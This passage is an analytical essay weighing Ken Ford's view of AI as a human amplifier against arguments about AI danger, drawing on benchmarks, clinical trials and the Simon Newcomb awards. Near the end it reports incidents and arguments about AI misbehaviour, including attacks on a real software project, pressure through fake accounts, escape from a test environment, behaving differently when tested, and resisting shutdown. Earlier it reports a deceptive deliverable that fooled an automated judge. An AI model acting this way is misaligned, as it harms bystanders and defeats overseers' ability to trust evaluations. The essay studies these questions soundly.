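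In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, passed 2.5 per cent of projects. Many of the failures were crude, such as an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 per cent by mid-2026. In those tests, each agent had up to 24 hours per project, and a second AI agent took the client's place and criticised its drafts. Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, reached 41.3 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8 per cent.

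Suppose a homeowner who cannot draw a floor plan uses such an agent to get one. By Ford's definition the agent is a prosthesis, but it has also replaced the person she used to hire. If an architect gives the agent the same job, it duplicates an ability she has and adds to her output, so it looks more like an orthosis, even though she does not use that ability. Ford's definitions cover only the user and the device, so they leave out the freelancer who loses the commission.

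The homeowner may also be unable to tell whether the plan is right, whereas people can usually tell whether their glasses work. For one bathroom project, GPT-5.5 made a crude 3D model but delivered an attractive picture that came from an image generator, not from the model. Anyone who opened the model could see this. An automated judge built by the Center for AI Safety accepted 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.25 per cent. The center thinks the judge failed because checking such work requires much the same skills as doing it. A client who uses an agent as a prosthesis may have similar trouble checking its work.

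The index leaves out much of what Ford cares about. Mazeika and colleagues excluded work that requires talking to the client or working in a team, where individual fit would matter most. Brand and Burnham (2026) add in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that the projects are well defined and self-contained, so even a high score would not mean that AI could take over a whole profession. In November 2026, Hong tested six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group, and reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

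Some freelancers may gain from AI while others lose work. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance platform Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. That fits Ford's hope that AI will make workers more capable, but it does not show that the freelancers who lost work are the ones winning these projects.

### Whether people do better with AI

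For years the best evidence came from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, which is consistent with Ford's basic claim. But the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone.

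The average combines two opposite results, which is awkward for Ford. When people were better than the AI, adding the AI gave a gain of 0.46 over the people alone, but when the AI was better, adding a person gave a loss of 0.54 compared with the AI alone. People apparently knew when to overrule a weaker AI but often overruled a stronger one wrongly. If this pattern holds, adding a person will lower the score on more tasks as AI improves. Most of the experiments involved choosing between fixed options, and only about a tenth involved creating something, where the results looked more favourable. The AI systems tested are also old by the standards of late 2026.

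Two large trials from 2025 are more encouraging. Hernström and colleagues reported on a Swedish breast-screening trial that randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan. In the other group, an AI system rated the scans for risk, sent most of them to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, and marked suspicious areas. Radiologists working with the AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the control group, and did 44 per cent fewer readings. The designers had decided in advance which work needed a second check, much as IHMC's designers did for their robot.

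In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues assigned 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble to develop product ideas alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Compared with the solutions from individuals without AI, those from pairs without AI were 0.24 standard deviations better, those from individuals with AI were 0.37 better, and those from pairs with AI were 0.39 better. So a human partner added little when someone already had AI. The trial did not test AI working alone, so it doesn't show how much the person added.

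### Losing the skill

Glasses correct the light before it reaches the eye, but the wearer still does all the looking. An AI system that points out what to look at does part of it for them. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied a possible effect of this at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to spot polyps during colonoscopy. They compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI before its introduction with 648 done without AI afterwards. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of the earlier examinations and 22.4 per cent of the later ones. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

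Hernández-Orallo and Vold call it atrophy when losing a tool leaves a person worse off than before they had it. The Polish result is consistent with atrophy but does not prove it, because the researchers did not randomly assign patients or clinics, and patients or workloads may have changed between the two periods.

Randomised trials show a similar risk for people who are still learning. In Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), 52 programmers learned an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant were not significantly faster at the task, and they scored 50 per cent on a later quiz, compared with 67 per cent for those without one. Participants who asked the assistant to explain things tended to learn more than those who let it write the code.

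Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of design with nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. Some practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, and others with a version that gave hints prepared by teachers and withheld the answers. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48 per cent, but its users did 17 per cent worse than the control group in an exam taken without the chatbot. The version with hints raised practice scores by 127 per cent, but its users did only about as well as the control group in the exam.

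## Ford's arguments against fear of superhuman AI

Ford has argued publicly more often with people who fear machines that outdo humans at nearly everything and slip out of their control than with people who rely on AI too much. He has long wanted to build some machines of this kind, so he can't answer that fear by calling them impossible. In 1995 Hayes and Ford proposed "superhumanly intelligent artifacts" that people would use to strengthen their own thinking, as they use hydraulic power to strengthen their muscles. That year they also started a mock prize for scholars who claimed to have shown that AI could not work.

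### The Simon Newcomb Awards

Hayes and Ford named the prize after Simon Newcomb (1835–1909), an astronomer who ran the US Nautical Almanac Office for twenty years and argued that humans could not achieve heavier-than-air flight. Some of his physics was sound, such as his point that doubling every dimension of a flying machine increases its weight eightfold but its wing area only fourfold. Newcomb also asked how a pilot held up by speed alone could stop, to which Hayes and Ford replied, "Very carefully." They dated his article to 1901, but *The Independent* published it in October 1903, eight weeks before the Wright brothers' first powered flight.

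The prize for the silliest published argument against AI was to be a small statue called a Simon. An argument could win only once, unless someone found a significant new variation on it, and arguments by AI researchers did not qualify. The ideal winner was an eminent scholar from another field who had half understood a technical point. In 1995 Hayes and Ford excluded several complaints as unworthy of the prize, including the bare assertion that computers lack intuition, scorn for the field's early predictions, and any claim that things would be worse if AI succeeded. They therefore considered warnings about the effects of AI too weak even for this prize, and did not reply to them.

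The first round had nine nominees and four winners:

- Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley, won a lifetime achievement award for his book *What Computers Can't Do* and its later edition.
- Joseph Rychlak, a psychologist at Loyola University of Chicago, won for arguing that computers can't fully grasp the "or" that means "one or the other or both", because their hardware relies on the "or" that excludes both.
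- John Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley, won for two arguments. In the first, a man follows rules for handling Chinese symbols without understanding Chinese. In the second, Searle claimed that under some description the wall behind him was running a word processor.
- Roger Penrose, a mathematician and physicist at Oxford, won for an argument from Gödel's theorem.

The citation for Penrose is the most substantial. Kurt Gödel had shown that almost any consistent formal system contains a true sentence that the system cannot prove. Penrose reasoned that if he were an algorithm, there would be such a sentence for him too. But because he understands Gödel's proof, he could see that the sentence was true, which the algorithm could not do. He concluded that he is not an algorithm. Hayes and Ford replied that this works only if Penrose is logically consistent and can see the truth of every true mathematical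 sentence. They praised him for stating both assumptions, which most people who use the argument miss. But they found that he merely asserted the second, and defended the first by saying that mathematicians have direct contact with a Platonic world of truths. "So much for Gödel's second theorem!" they wrote, referring to Gödel's proof that such a system cannot establish its own consistency. They called much of the rest of Penrose's book thoughtful and entertaining.

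This criticism is good, because Gödel's proof shows only that the sentence is true if the system is consistent, and a machine can prove that much about itself. Hayes and Ford offered no such rebuttal with the award to Dreyfus, because they said they could not find a clear argument in his books. Yet Dreyfus held that experts do not work by following explicit rules, which is close to Ford's view that experts cannot recite most of what they know.

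A year later, in *The 1996 Simon Newcomb Award*, Ford and Hayes (1996) complained that hardly any other subject was attacked as often or as bitterly as AI. They wrote that some recent articles claimed to prove once again that AI was impossible, and that others called the idea a symptom of a cancer in the culture.

### From "you can't" to "you shouldn't"

By 2015, Ford and colleagues wrote, the conversation about AI had gone in about a decade from "you can't do it" to "you shouldn't do it". They saw the same shift in the history of vaccination, splitting the atom, gene manipulation and flight, which they discussed at most length. While the Wright brothers were demonstrating their planes, the president of the National Academy of Sciences was still arguing that they could not succeed. By the 1920s, they wrote, books were calling for an international agreement to outlaw flight, and lobbyists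 in capitals around the world wanted laws against it.

Ford has drawn the parallel between AI and human flight for many audiences. He described it to the Irish news site Silicon Republic for *Fears of AI run amok just like fears of first human flight* (2015), when Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking had recently warned that AI might end mankind. In the abstract of his talk "On Computational Wings", published by EMBC, he said he would draw attention to the parallel rather than go into the arguments about danger. *Video of Ken Ford's lecture on AI now available*, a notice for a lecture in Pensacola, offers the parallel as an alternative to Musk's warning to a meeting of governors that they should regulate AI before robots started killing people in the street. Ford was also due to discuss the perils of AI, "real and imagined", in a talk at UCLA, but the organisers cancelled it.

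Ford's history is less reliable than he makes it sound. The academy president in his story is probably Newcomb, who was only its vice-president, in the 1880s. Ford and his co-authors name no book, lobbyist or bill from the campaign to outlaw flight. The better-known campaigns were against bombing. In 1899 governments meeting at The Hague agreed to a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons. In 1923 jurists drafted rules against bombing meant to terrorise civilians, but no government ratified them. At the disarmament conference of 1932, France proposed to put bombers and large civil aircraft under international control. American aircraft makers themselves asked Washington for regulation, because they doubted that the public would fly without it. Congress responded in 1926 with a law under which the government licensed pilots, certified aircraft and investigated crashes.

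The people who feared bombers were right. One raid on Tokyo in March 1945 killed roughly 100,000 people. That does not show that anyone should have banned aeroplanes. Passenger flying became extremely safe, partly because governments regulated it and investigators studied each crash. But a reader who did not know Ford's conclusion might well take this history as a case for acting early on specific dangers.

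Splitting the atom is an even more awkward example for Ford. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine", and twelve years later the United States destroyed two cities with atomic bombs. The people who had said "you can't" were wrong, and many of those who said "you shouldn't" had a point. Ford's other examples support him better, since vaccination has saved many lives and the worst fears about gene manipulation have not come true. Overall, the list shows that people are often alarmed by new technology and are sometimes right to be. It could not include a technology that wiped out humanity, because no one would have survived to record it.

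It's also doubtful that the critics of AI changed sides. Searle and Dreyfus did not start predicting superintelligence, and the warnings mostly came from other people, including some founders of the field. Turing said in a 1951 lecture that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. His wartime colleague I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that the first "ultraintelligent" machine would be the last invention people would need to make, if it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. In 1995 Hayes and Ford mentioned the "many people" who worried about what superintelligences might do, twenty years before Ford described this worry as new.

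Ford's parallel does give a reason to discount alarm that isn't backed by an argument. People have been frightened of so many things that turned out well that widespread fear of AI is little evidence of danger. Anyone who wants to be taken seriously has to explain how AI would cause harm, and Ford has an argument about that too.

### Machines that are too human

Ford thinks people imagine the wrong kind of machine. He told Silicon Republic that the machines in stories about superhuman AI are often dangerous because they are "too human", not because they are too intelligent. His example is HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that kills most of its spaceship's crew. He says HAL reflects the old ambition to create an artificial person. Engineers who gave up that ambition would have no reason to build in the traits that make HAL dangerous.

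He and Hayes had made the same point in a footnote to their 1995 paper on the Turing test. They suggested that the worries came from imagining a machine with "superhuman political ambition" and a weakness for human moral temptation. They conceded that building such a machine might be unwise, but said that even Turing's game did not require one.

HAL does not fit this description very well. In Arthur C. Clarke's novel, HAL's designers built it to report the truth, but the mission's planners order it to hide the purpose of the voyage from the two astronauts who are awake. The conflict produces something like a neurosis, which supports Ford. But HAL turns on the crew when they plan to disconnect it, and it means to complete the mission without them. A machine with no feelings, built only to complete the mission, would have the same reason to stop them.

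This is the idea behind instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as resources and continued operation. Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist, set out an early version in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). His example was a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. It can't win if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. It would play better with more computing power, so it has a reason to acquire more, and unless its designers take precautions, it will have no reason to avoid using other people's computers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He also claimed that an intelligent machine could have almost any final goal, so even a very intelligent one would not necessarily come to share human values.

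This reasoning does not depend on ambition, so the footnote does not answer it. But the reasoning does assume that the agent pursues its goal over a long period, understands that people might interfere, and has no competing instruction to let them. A program that finishes one small task and stops would gain almost nothing from resisting shutdown. Most of the aids Ford had in mind in 1995 were like that, but an agent that works for hours on a large project is closer to Omohundro's robot.

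Ford's argument may also give him a reason to worry about language models, because their developers first train them to imitate human writing, including accounts of fear, ambition and revenge and many stories about murderous computers. Listeners to *STEM-Talk* have asked Ford about what such models can produce. In *Episode 145* (2022), one asked about LaMDA, a Google chatbot that an engineer believed was sentient and afraid of being turned off. In *Episode 159* (2023), another asked about reports that Microsoft's Bing chatbot had told a journalist it wanted to be alive, steal nuclear secrets and create a deadly virus.

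These chatbots were probably continuing a familiar kind of story, and nothing they wrote shows that they wanted anything. A model that plays HAL in conversation is merely embarrassing, but if someone gives it access to other computers, it could do damage by acting out the part, whether or not it wants anything. Developers do train models further to behave well, so the human material they started from need not determine how they act. But if machines are dangerous because they are too human, engineers have created much of the danger through their choice of training method, and someone has to check that the further training has removed it.

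### Useful aids and the golem

Ford's next argument is about timing. In 2015, he and his colleagues wrote that devices to amplify human thought were "now and near" and that "a computational Golem is not". In Jewish legend, a golem is a clay figure that its maker brings to life as a servant, and in some versions it runs out of control. Ford and his colleagues thought most uses of AI had been good for society and would continue to be for the foreseeable future.

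The forecast was right about aids to human thought. AI helped Swedish radiologists find more cancers with fewer readings, which is just the sort of help Ford wanted. The second half of the forecast is harder to judge. Nobody has built an artificial person in the full sense, but by late 2026 models could pass for people in typed conversation. The best agent could complete about two in five of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, though no model had met the standard Epoch AI sets for its own staff.

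Such an agent falls between the two things that Ford and his co-authors described. It does much more on its own than a pair of glasses, but it has no body and no life outside its task. Most people who warn about AI think a system could be dangerous without either, as long as it can plan, act on other computers and keep going after people stop watching. Developers have built such systems while trying to make useful products.

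Aids to thought can also bring superhuman AI nearer if AI researchers use them. In August 2026, Kernagis and Ford took up a question from a listener who had learned that developers used an earlier version of ChatGPT to program a later one, and who wondered whether this was a good idea. By Ford's definition, a coding assistant is an orthosis for a programmer, and some programmers use it to build stronger AI.

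In the 2015 interview with Silicon Republic, Ford said that AI would probably keep advancing rapidly, and recalled that aviation had gone from the Wright brothers to Neil Armstrong in less than a lifetime. If AI keeps to anything like that pace, the claim that superhuman AI is "not near" is a reason to put other problems first for a while, but it is less reassuring for anyone planning for the next few decades.

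### Whose ethics?

In his 2019 interview with WUWF, Ford set aside the idea of machines running amok but said there were legitimate ways that AI "could be seriously misused". Two years earlier, he had told Cardé that society seemed to have traded privacy for convenience. He said people agree to let apps collect their data without reading the terms, and mentioned a company that had slipped in a clause demanding the user's first-born child, which nobody noticed. He did not consider this informed consent, or really consent at all. He also worried that people would spend time with devices at the expense of time with one another.

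In all these cases some person or company does the harm, or people do it to themselves. That fits what Ford told WUWF, that what matters is the ethics of the people who deploy the machine. He said that connecting ethics to the technology was a way of "abdicating responsibility" for what we do with it. The national commission he was then starting to serve on later took a similar position on autonomous weapons.

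This is a sensible view about blame, because a company that sells a careless product should not be able to say that the software did it. But Ford also used it to play down the danger, which requires a different claim, that machines will do serious harm only when somebody means them to or uses them badly. He also told Cardé that machines should not frighten us, because human ingenuity produced them, but it produced nuclear weapons too, and we have reason to be frightened of those.

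Ford's own institute, IHMC, had begun to treat the machine's conduct as a problem for designers. Cardé describes an IHMC project on the ethics of self-driving cars, led by the computer scientist Brent Venable with a grant from the Future of Life Institute, which is funded in part by Musk. One of her students, Kyle Bogosian, was looking for ways to program moral philosophy into an algorithm. He explained that nobody can check or override every decision a machine makes when it handles large amounts of data. The ethics still come from Venable and her students, as Ford could point out, but the car has to apply them on the road when none of the researchers is there.

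In July 2026, a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, made clearer what can happen when it doesn't work. The institute was testing Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and its safeguards against hacking off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute reported that no harm resulted. In October it published its account, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. When its researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no part in the test, it attacked just as often, though when asked separately it often answered that such an attack would be harmful.

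Ford could fairly say that people made the decisions that mattered. They chose to connect the model to the internet and to turn off its safeguards, and they should answer for it. But they did not intend to attack a stranger's software. The model could also describe the ethics of the situation correctly without acting on them, so it would not have been enough for the people in charge to have good values, even if the model knew what those values were.

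In a second case that July, OpenAI's agents got out of a testing environment, went online and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Listeners asked Kernagis and Ford about it. At a debate recorded in the American Museum of Natural History's *Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate Videos*, Nate Soares, who runs a research institute that warns against building superintelligence, objected to the common idea that AI will be dangerous if we hand it weapons. He said humanity did not become a dangerous species "because somebody else gave us guns", since people made the guns themselves. Both incidents fell far short of what Soares fears, but in each the systems did things nobody had asked for.

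### The case that AI is a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have made a better case for Ford's side than he has. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI is a tool that people can and should keep under control, and they explain why they expect this to remain possible. They also count electricity as a normal technology, so by "normal" they don't mean minor.

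Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish what an AI system can do in a laboratory from how widely people use it. Inventors may improve a technology quickly, but organisations adopt it slowly because they have to change how they work. Factory owners, for example, needed decades to get much out of electric motors because they first had to redesign their factories. Adoption is slower still where mistakes can do serious harm, as in medicine. They therefore expect the effects of AI to spread over decades, which leaves time to notice problems and fix them.

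They also separate intelligence from power. A system gets power over the world when people give it access to money, machinery or decisions, and businesses have good reasons not to give that access to a system they can't rely on. An AI that takes instructions so literally that it would ruin a company to meet a sales target would probably have made similar mistakes on much smaller jobs, long before anyone put it in charge of a company. They would place most defences against misuse outside the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, but an email filter can check where the message came from and where its links lead.

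This improves on Ford's version because it does not depend on a doubtful story about the 1920s or on whether machines have human motives. It also gives the deployer a specific task, which is to withhold access until a system has earned it. The rapid rise in Remote Labor Index scores does not refute it, because the scores measure ability, and employers may still take years to reorganise work around agents.

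The argument relies heavily on trials. A business can extend its trust in steps only if a system behaves in small trials much as it will when more is at stake, and the AI Security Institute's replays give some reason to doubt that. Newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5 had, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor would hope to see from developers who learn from failures. But the newer models also said more often that they were being tested. Some of the improvement may therefore depend on the model thinking it is in a test, and a deployer who saw only the lower attack rate could not tell how much.
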